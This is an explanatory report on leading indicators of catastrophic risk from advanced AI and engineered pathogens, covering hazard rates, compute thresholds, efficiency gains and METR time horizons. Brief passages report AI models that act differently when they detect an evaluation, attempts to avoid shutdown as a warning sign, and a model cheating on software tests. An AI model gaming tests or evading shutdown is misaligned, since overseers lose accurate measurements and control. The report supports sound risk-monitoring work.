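# Measurable leading indicators of catastrophic risk from advanced AI and engineered pathogens

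## What is a leading indicator of catastrophic risk?

A leading indicator of catastrophic risk is a measurable quantity that changes before the danger of a catastrophe does, or before the harm occurs, early enough for someone to act on it. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or comparable worldwide disruption. It includes existential risk, the chance of a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Advanced AI and engineered pathogens are two possible sources of catastrophic risk that have drawn particular attention. Advanced AI refers to general-purpose systems that rival skilled people across a wide range of tasks. Engineered pathogens are viruses or bacteria that someone has altered or built to be more dangerous.

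No one can observe the yearly chance of such a catastrophe, so researchers and governments watch measurable proxies instead. These include the computing power that goes into new AI models, scores on tests of AI ability, the price of made-to-order DNA, the share of DNA orders that suppliers check, and accidents that stopped short of disaster. Doctors similarly treat high blood pressure as a sign of future strokes, but they have the records of millions of patients, many of whom later had strokes. No comparable record exists for worldwide catastrophes.

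### The hazard rate

All these proxies stand in for the hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, usually per year, given that none has yet happened. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the formula for converting it into a chance of survival. If the hazard rates for all the years in a period add up to X, the chance of surviving that period is e^(−X). At a steady 0.2% a year, X is 0.2 over a century, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.2), or about 82%, and the chance of catastrophe is about 18%. This is slightly less than the 20% that simple multiplication gives, because each year's risk applies only if the world has survived the years before.

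The formula can also convert a probability over a century into an annual rate. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century at 1 in 6, a figure that the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh cites in his Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). A constant hazard rate of about 0.18% a year would produce that probability. Natural causes such as asteroids account for very little of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural extinction rate is below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on past natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species. A rate of 0.2% a year is more than 1,700 times that ceiling.

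Leigh compares these risks with house fires. The annual chance of a fire in a given house is about 1 in 300, the same order of magnitude as the hazard rates above. Insurers can price fire risk because many houses burn every year. But there is only one world, and it would probably get through a century without a catastrophe whether the hazard rate was 0.2% a year (an 82% chance) or 0.02% (98%). If the rate doubled from 0.2% to 0.4% for ten years and then fell back, the century's total risk would rise from about 18% to about 20%, and probably nothing in those ten years would reveal the change.

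Without a direct measurement of the risk, we have to rely on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. For the rapid case, the median estimates were 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. If we treat these medians as points on one curve, the hazard rate is about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.1% a year after that. This conversion is rough because the medians for different dates may come from different people. The survey defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That is a much higher bar than millions of deaths but well short of extinction, so the survey's percentages are not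 directly comparable with Ord's.

Some industries base decisions on estimated failure rates. In US aviation, for example, failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite this standard in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, but they judge direct estimates of risk from advanced AI to be "still highly unreliable" and advise companies to rely mainly on measures of what a model can do.

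### From inputs to harm

A catastrophe develops in stages, and something can be measured at each one. Inputs such as chips, data and laboratory materials produce a capability. People then gain access to it, safeguards stop some of the dangerous uses, and those that get through cause incidents. A few incidents could become catastrophic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes one such pathway for weapons of mass destruction, in which a model has the relevant knowledge, someone releases an agent, and large numbers of people are injured or die. Chin calls the model's capability the "hazard", in the safety engineer's sense of a potential source of harm, because the same knowledge serves medical research as well as weapons. Whether the capability leads to harm depends on the later stages of the pathway.

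The best-measured input to AI development is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Running at that speed for a week, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This is an example of a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a law or policy applies. Running at full speed, about 53,000 A100s would reach it in a week, or about 1,000 in a year.

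DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases, whose order carries an organism's genetic instructions. Gene synthesis means making DNA with a sequence of bases that the customer specifies, without needing a natural sample. Synthesis screening means checking customers and their orders for signs of dangerous use. The price of synthetic DNA is therefore one of the inputs, and screening is one of the safeguards.

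Measurements taken early in the chain leave more time to respond but give weaker evidence of risk. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins but can test capabilities only once there is a model, and incidents can be reported only after something has gone wrong. Heim and Koessler describe compute as a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation is 0.7 between compute and capability, between capability and serious incidents, and between incidents and harm, and that each quantity depends linearly on only the one before it. The correlation between compute and harm is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, so differences in compute account for only about 12% of the variation in harm.

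### Capability and defence

The chain contains forces that push in opposite directions, and Leigh's lecture puts them into a single expression. Let A be the stock of potentially dangerous capability and D the stock of defensive capacity. The probability of extinction, p, is a function of both:

p = p(A, D), with ∂p/∂A > 0 and ∂p/∂D < 0.

The probability rises with dangerous capability (A) and falls with defence (D), if the other stays the same. For AI, Leigh includes more powerful models, greater autonomy and stronger hacking ability in A. D includes research on making models follow human intentions, tests, monitoring, and institutions willing to slow a release when warning signs appear. For biology, A includes easier pathogen design and cheaper DNA synthesis, while D includes rapid diagnostics, disease surveillance, adaptable vaccine technology and secure laboratories.

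We cannot tell from dangerous capability (A) alone whether risk is rising or falling. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of extinction (p) is proportional to A divided by defence (D). When capability grows by 50%, the probability falls by a quarter if defence doubles, but rises by about 36% if defence grows by only 10%.

Leigh also says that risk worsens when A grows faster than D. That is true under the simple ratio above, but the two inequalities do not guarantee it. Whether it holds depends on how strongly p responds to each stock, which nobody has measured. The two stocks also lack comparable units. Compute can be measured in FLOP and synthetic DNA by its price per base, but a trustworthy public-health institution has no natural unit. Indicators chosen because they are easy to measure will therefore tend to cover A more than D, and they can show risk rising in years when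 protection has kept pace.

Some developments add to both stocks. Leigh notes that faster DNA synthesis supports both medical research and malicious experiments. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version of their paper, similarly argues that where risky technologies already exist, further technological development in general can lower the danger by bringing forward technical remedies. A fall in the price of DNA is therefore ambiguous on its own, but more informative alongside a figure for how many orders suppliers screen.

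### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists sort business-cycle statistics by timing. Building permits tend to fall before a recession, industrial production falls during it, and long-term unemployment peaks after it. Indicators of catastrophic risk can be sorted the same way, provided one specifies what they are supposed to lead. A plan for a very large training run is a leading indicator of new AI capabilities. The capabilities of a model already in public use are a coincident indicator, since the hazard rate changes as they become available. A death toll is a lagging indicator because it changes only after the harm has occurred.

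It is harder to say whether incidents are leading indicators. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that US intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to spot preparations for attack. It distinguishes an indicator, which is something to watch for, from an indication, which is evidence that it is happening. For example, an AI system's attempts to avoid shutdown would be an indicator, and a documented attempt would be an indication. The paper's warning scale starts at level 0, where nothing has been observed. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 requires a consistent pattern across several incidents. At level 4, incidents are widespread and measurable harm has occurred, and at level 5, corrective measures no longer work. A laboratory finding at level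 1 may leave years to respond. Level 4 is reached only after harm has occurred, but it may still be a leading indicator of something much worse.

An early signal counts as a leading indicator only if it leaves enough time to respond. Six months' notice of a dangerous capability is plenty for a company that can postpone a release, but too short for a legislature that needs two years to pass a law.

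A leading indicator also need not cause the harm it precedes. Expert forecasts might rise before a disaster, but persuading the experts to lower them would protect no one. Training compute, by contrast, helps produce AI capability, so limiting compute can limit capability. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data, optimisation and new model designs can all raise capability without more compute. If a government regulates an indicator that is only a symptom, the danger remains and the indicator can become less reliable. For example, companies that face penalties for reported incidents may stop looking for them.

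Lists of warning signs often mix leading indicators with lagging ones. *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, a statement from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), proposes thresholds for computing power and demonstrations of dangerous abilities, but also for job losses, lawsuits and cyberattacks. The first two can change before any harm occurs, while a lawsuit normally follows it. Its stronger argument is for setting the thresholds in advance, so that governments do not get used to each small deterioration and react only when the problem is dire. The statement does not specify who should do the monitoring.

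### Four tests for an indicator

A useful indicator is measurable, early, tied to the hazard rate and hard to manipulate. Heim and Koessler say training compute meets some version of all four criteria, and their reasons illustrate what each criterion requires.

An indicator is measurable if different people who apply the same method get roughly the same figure. Compute is easy to calculate, but Heim and Koessler concede that no standard method exists and that analysts disagree over whether to count the additional training a model receives after its main run. An indicator is early if the figure is available before the decision it should inform. Compute easily meets this condition because a developer knows the approximate total when it plans the run.

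Compute's main weakness as a leading indicator is its weak link to the hazard rate. Koessler and colleagues consider capability a better proxy for risk, and they would ideally base decisions on direct estimates of risk if those were reliable. Their ranking reflects the same trade-off along the causal chain, in which the measures most closely tied to harm are the hardest to obtain.

Some indicators are easier to manipulate than others. A developer that trains with less compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a less capable model, which removes much of the reason to evade the threshold. Capability tests lack that protection, because the model being tested can distort the result. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collect cases in which AI models behaved differently when they detected an evaluation. Direct risk estimates can be skewed by the people who make them, and Koessler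 and colleagues warn that a limit on estimated risk would give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

The table places the main candidates, including time horizon and uplift, along the chain. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Uplift is how much more a person can accomplish with an AI system than without it.

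| Candidate | Link of the chain | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Inputs (AI) | Leading |
| Price of synthetic DNA | Inputs (biology) | Leading |
| Time horizons and test scores | Capability | Leading before a model's release, coincident after it |
| Uplift | Capability and access | Leading before a model's release, coincident after it |
| Cost and coverage of synthesis screening | Safeguards | Leading or coincident |
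| Incidents and near misses | Incidents | Lagging for the failure itself, possibly leading for a larger one |
| Deaths and damage | Harm | Lagging |
| GDP, interest rates and other aggregate economic measures (figures for a whole economy or market) | No single link | Varies by measure |

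## How well does training compute track the danger from AI?

Training compute predicts an AI model's capabilities fairly well when designs, data and training methods stay the same. In practice these change quickly, and the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Compute is therefore more useful for choosing which models regulators should examine than for measuring the danger.

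### Estimating training compute

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It learns from text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from the token takes roughly four more, because the computer has to work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, put the ratio of backward to forward operations at close to 2 to 1. This gives six operations for every parameter and token:

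training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta published the figures needed to estimate the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. It trained the model's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the training compute was about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

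Outsiders who lack those figures can estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' top speed and the utilisation, which is the share of top speed that the chips reach in practice. Meta reported using about 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each of which can perform 989 trillion operations a second. At full speed, the chips would have completed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps a public database of AI models, gives 30–50% as the typical utilisation for large training runs, which implies between 3.3 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That range includes the figure from the first method.

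Most estimates are less certain. Epoch AI labels its records "confident" if they should be accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30. If a speculative estimate is 10^26 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, so the model could be above or below the EU's threshold.

Newer training methods make it even harder to estimate compute from hardware. After pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text, developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Chips spend much of this stage generating text, and their utilisation is lower when they do. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% utilisation for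 pre-training but 5–20% for reinforcement learning, and its appendix goes as low as 1%. An analyst who assumed 40% for chips that ran at 5% would overstate the compute eightfold.

When both methods fail, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses Epoch AI's data, describes this fallback in a footnote. These estimates cannot be used as evidence that compute predicts test scores, because they were derived from test scores.

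### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler base their case on scaling laws. When researchers train models of the same design with more compute, the models' average error in predicting text, known as the loss, falls along a smooth curve. Models with lower loss usually perform better on practical tasks, and more capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or they pursue the wrong goals. A developer can therefore expect, before training starts, that a run with ten times the compute of its last one will produce a more capable model.

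Heim and Koessler acknowledge exceptions to each step in this argument. Loss can fall smoothly while a practical skill jumps suddenly, especially on a test that gives credit only for an exactly correct answer. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, although further scaling reversed some of those results.

Compute also leaves evidence outside the company that uses it. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can report this without seeing the model's design or training data. Capability tests, by contrast, usually require access to the model.

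Finally, compute is closely tied to cost. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million and 10^25 about $7 million, at a chip rental price they considered optimistic. Most universities and small companies could not afford to cross a threshold in that range, so it would not affect them.

### What compute leaves out

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are short-sighted. She said they ignore what developers can gain by running a finished model differently, and assume a stable relationship between compute and capability that the evidence does not support. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands the purpose of the thresholds, which is to pick out models for closer study, but they agree that the link between compute and risk is crude.

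Training compute is a crude measure of danger partly because a model's abilities also depend on the quality of its data. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, came close to xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. It attributes the result to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, reports that Grok 4 learned from more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Similar scores on a few tests do not prove equal ability elsewhere, but both examples show that size and performance can be only loosely related across companies.

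Improvements made after pre-training can add a lot of capability with little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. When they wrote, fine-tuning typically added about 1% to a model's compute, so someone tracking compute alone would have recorded almost no change.

A model with filters that block dangerous requests also has the same training compute as a stolen copy with the filters removed, though the two pose very different risks. The danger depends, too, on how many people want to cause harm, how skilled they are, and whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers.

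### The efficiency problem

Even if none of those factors changed, a fixed amount of compute would not correspond to a fixed level of capability. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs

C / g^t

If a capability needs 10^26 FLOP of training compute today and efficiency triples every year, it will need about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in three years. The first model with that capability would exceed the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold by a factor of ten, but a model trained three years later could have the same capability and stay below the threshold. If efficiency improved sixfold every year, the requirement would fall to about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP over the same period.

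The cost of training falls faster than the compute required because chips improve too. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Combined with a threefold annual efficiency gain, that would cut the cost of a $70 million training run to about $1 million in three years. A sixfold annual gain would cut it to about $120,000.

Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute needed for a given performance is falling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, begins with three well-known figures that seem to agree that it halves every six to eight months. One is Epoch AI's estimate, which concerns the compute needed to train models. Another comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which instead measured the price of running finished models. The third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive,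 Dario Amodei.

Two further estimates come from comparing training compute with capability directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a common scale and estimates how quickly the compute needed for each level of capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks at the model that reached each level with the least training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) instead relies on experiments in which researchers retrained older designs with and without particular improvements.

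| What the estimate measures | Yearly gain | Time for a 10^26 requirement to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute for fixed performance, from 231 language models of 2012–2023 (Epoch AI) | 3× (95% interval 1.5–64×) | 2.1 years |
| Training compute for a fixed capability score (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 6× (2–50×) | 1.3 years |
| Least training compute of any model to reach a score (MIRI) | 16–60× | 7–10 months |
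| Improvements in model design and training, at about 10^23 FLOP (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*) | 2.2× | 2.9 years |
| Price of running open models at a fixed score, after removing hardware gains (*The Price of Progress*) | About 3× | Not applicable, since it concerns running costs |

MIRI's measure is the most relevant to the spread of dangerous capabilities, because a single cheap model is enough to give many people access to a capability. However, the measure is highly sensitive to outliers and to errors in individual compute estimates.

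In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho surveys this evidence and guesses that efficiency across all stages of training improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. After three years, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.3 × 10^25 at the slow end of that interval, still above the EU's threshold, and 8 × 10^20 at the fast end.

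The estimates are so uncertain partly because they rest on few models. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a factor of about 244 million (5^12) in a year, so the gap between two companies in one summer is weak evidence of the whole field's pace.

The largest improvements may also work best at large scale. According to Ho, the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP in the experiments and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 puts the gain above 20,000, but 10^23 is five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If the pattern holds, developers with the most compute gain the most, and capabilities will reach small developers more slowly than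 the yearly averages imply.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes only about 2.6-fold of a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 to improvements that work equally well at every scale, which is about 9% a year. Tadepalli averages this with estimates for pre-training, image recognition and running costs, giving half the weight to running costs, and gets a gain of about 2.5× a year, far below Ho's tenfold guess. The gap is partly due to different aims, since Tadepalli is estimating how much work a fixed stock of chips can do once AI can perform a task.

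Tadepalli uses the figure to study whether AI could speed up AI research so much that progress accelerates without more chips or human researchers. This happens in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability. Uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined. Compute would be least useful as a warning sign during such an acceleration, because capability could rise rapidly while compute stayed the same.

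### Reinforcement learning, thinking time and distillation

Until 2025, each main version of OpenAI's GPT series used more training compute than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely broke this pattern. OpenAI had focused on post-training, the stages after pre-training, and applied it to a smaller model. Ranking the models by training compute would have placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary.

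The episode also weakens one of Heim and Koessler's recommendations. They advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% more compute, and at most about 14%, in the large models they knew of. As developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, counting only pre-training leaves out more of what makes a model capable.

A model can also become more capable after training, by reasoning longer before it answers or by producing many answers from which a program picks the best. *Beyond Training* notes that this sometimes takes about as much computation as a small training run. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step, achieved a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. The danger from a model therefore depends partly on how much its user can spend on each task, and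 running models is getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the level.

*Beyond Training* concludes that training compute no longer determines the capability of the most advanced models. That is correct if it means that training compute alone doesn't determine capability. But training compute still matters, because longer reasoning works much better in a model that is already strong.

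Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, makes training compute an even less reliable guide to danger. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Analysts usually leave out the teacher's compute, so the smaller model looks far more efficient than it otherwise would. A company can also distill a competitor's model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese company MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models. Because distillation needs a stronger teacher, it does more to spread existing capabilities than to create new ones.

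These methods also make outside checks harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that monitors can currently distinguish training from ordinary use by the patterns of computation on the chips, but that these patterns may become more alike. Reinforcement learning is already harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because much of it consists of a model generating text, as it would for a customer.

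### Which laws use compute thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under a recital to the Act, compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data counts towards the total. The developer can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such risk. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as one sign that a model counts as general-purpose.

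California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later tuning. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A small company that crosses the compute threshold as computing gets cheaper is therefore exempt from these duties, even if its model is dangerous.

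President Biden's 2023 executive order set a general federal reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Large data centres can now reach these thresholds quickly. Epoch AI lists a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with computing power equal to about 700,000 H100 chips. A training run using the whole site at 40% utilisation would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 10 hours and 10^26 in just over four days.

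### What the public can still find out

The public now knows less about the largest models. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, training dataset sizes and training durations for several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders need those numbers for both of the main methods of estimating training compute.

In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary page still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch also estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Companies may have found other ways to improve their models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, or someone may have completed a much larger run without publishing enough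 for outsiders to measure it. Public information is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Epoch AI still publishes test results for the newest models. Its page *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra the highest score on its index of general capabilities in September 2026. But outsiders increasingly have to rely on company totals for compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers.

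A company's total spending on research compute is a poor guide to how much compute it used to train any single model. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Because these shares vary so much, an outsider who knew a company's exact research compute spending could still misjudge its final runs by more than a factor of two.

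### A filter for scrutiny, a poor measure of risk

Compute still works reasonably well for choosing which models to examine. If a model above the threshold is harmless, its developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork and testing. Heim and Koessler compare this use of compute with the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before starting a detailed risk assessment. Corporate secrecy is also less of an obstacle, since a regulator can require developers to report their compute. A new dangerous capability is most likely to appear first in one of the largest models, well above the threshold.

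A compute threshold is a weaker filter once a capability begins to spread. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, one that first takes 10^26 FLOP will drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about two years. Regulators can use that time to study the capability in larger models, but afterwards the threshold will no longer alert them to every new developer that has it. This matters most for dangers that grow with the number of people who have access, such as help with making a pathogen.

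Regulators could lower the threshold at the same pace, from 10^25 to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP over three years, but they would then have to process many more models, most of them harmless. They might not know how many to expect, since Epoch AI warns that the number of published models above 10^23 FLOP could easily be four times its projections. Heim and Koessler see reasons to raise or lower thresholds, and suggest adding other criteria such as the number of users or the results of capability tests.

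Compute performs much worse as a measure of risk. GPT-5 shows that compute can fall while capability rises, and no one has established how much a tenfold increase in compute changes the hazard rate. One possible correction is to use effective compute, which is a model's compute multiplied by the efficiency gains since some base year. But Ho's interval for those gains runs from 2× to 50× a year, a 25-fold difference. Three years after the base year, the high and low estimates of effective compute would differ by a factor of 25^3, or more than 15,000, even if we knew the model's actual compute exactly.

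Koessler and colleagues therefore argue that compute thresholds should not determine when a company may go ahead with a risky activity. For the same reason, training compute below the threshold is weak evidence that a model is safe, especially if the model learned from a larger one.

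## Do measurements of AI capability give better warning than compute?

Tests of what an AI model can do give less advance warning than training compute, but they detect improvements from better data, algorithms and post-training that compute does not measure. The best-known measure, the time horizon, became unreliable in 2026 as the strongest models approached the limit of its tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

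METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, pays skilled contractors to complete them, and records how long they take. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful contractors' times, or estimates it where it has no reliable times. The current collection, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks that take people between one second and more than 20 hours.

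METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model, which runs inside a scaffold, a program that lets it use tools and work through many steps. The model typically makes six to eight attempts at each task, and each counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, relating the chance of success to the logarithm of human working time. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%.

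METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula. Rewritten in doublings of task length, it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t)))

where p is the predicted success rate, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. The curve predicts that it will succeed on 65% of attempts at a 2-hour task and 35% at an 8-hour task. The 80% horizon is the task length t at which p is 0.8, so b × log₂(h / t) must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, and halving 4 hours 2.3 times gives about 48 minutes. The same curve puts the 99% horizon at just over a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would need many more tasks and would be highly sensitive to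 a few faulty ones.

A 4-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 4 hours, not that it works unattended for 4 hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the model may be much more reliable on some than on others. GPT-5's horizon on METR's older task collection falls between 90 minutes and 3 hours. On tasks in that range, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

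The human completion times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an employee who already knows the code. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that software can score. METR reports that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole, so a time horizon of a full working day does not mean that a model can do a day of a professional's work.

### The trend and the warning it gives

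The first four rows of the table below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The rows for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 include the correction and come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | Released or measured | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
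|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
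| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Outside the reliable range |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours | Depends on how METR scores cheating |

In January 2026, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

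Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its earlier collection of 170 tasks, the estimated doubling time of AI time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made growth look faster.

The trend also appears outside programming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a looser version of the method to nine sets of tests, including mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. Horizons grew at rates broadly similar to the seven-month doubling that METR had found for software, but their lengths differed widely between domains.

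Suppose the danger point is a horizon of 40 hours, a full working week. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) projected that AI agents might reach that horizon in software engineering by early 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. From there, AI would reach 40 hours in 5 months at the fast doubling time and 11 months at the slow one. If the model's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of the estimate's interval, it would take between 8 and 19 months. If it was 60.6 hours, the top, AI had already passed the danger point. Even 19 months is less than the two years of preparation that Clymer and colleagues say most safety practices require.

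### Why the measure has reached its ceiling

To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more, and METR timed people on 5 of those 31. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

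The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was already so wide that David Rein, a METR researcher, warned readers against relying on the headline figure. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," he wrote in a comment quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI. When METR excluded the tasks it had made public, the model's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of optimisation tasks at which the model excelled accounted for almost all the difference. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

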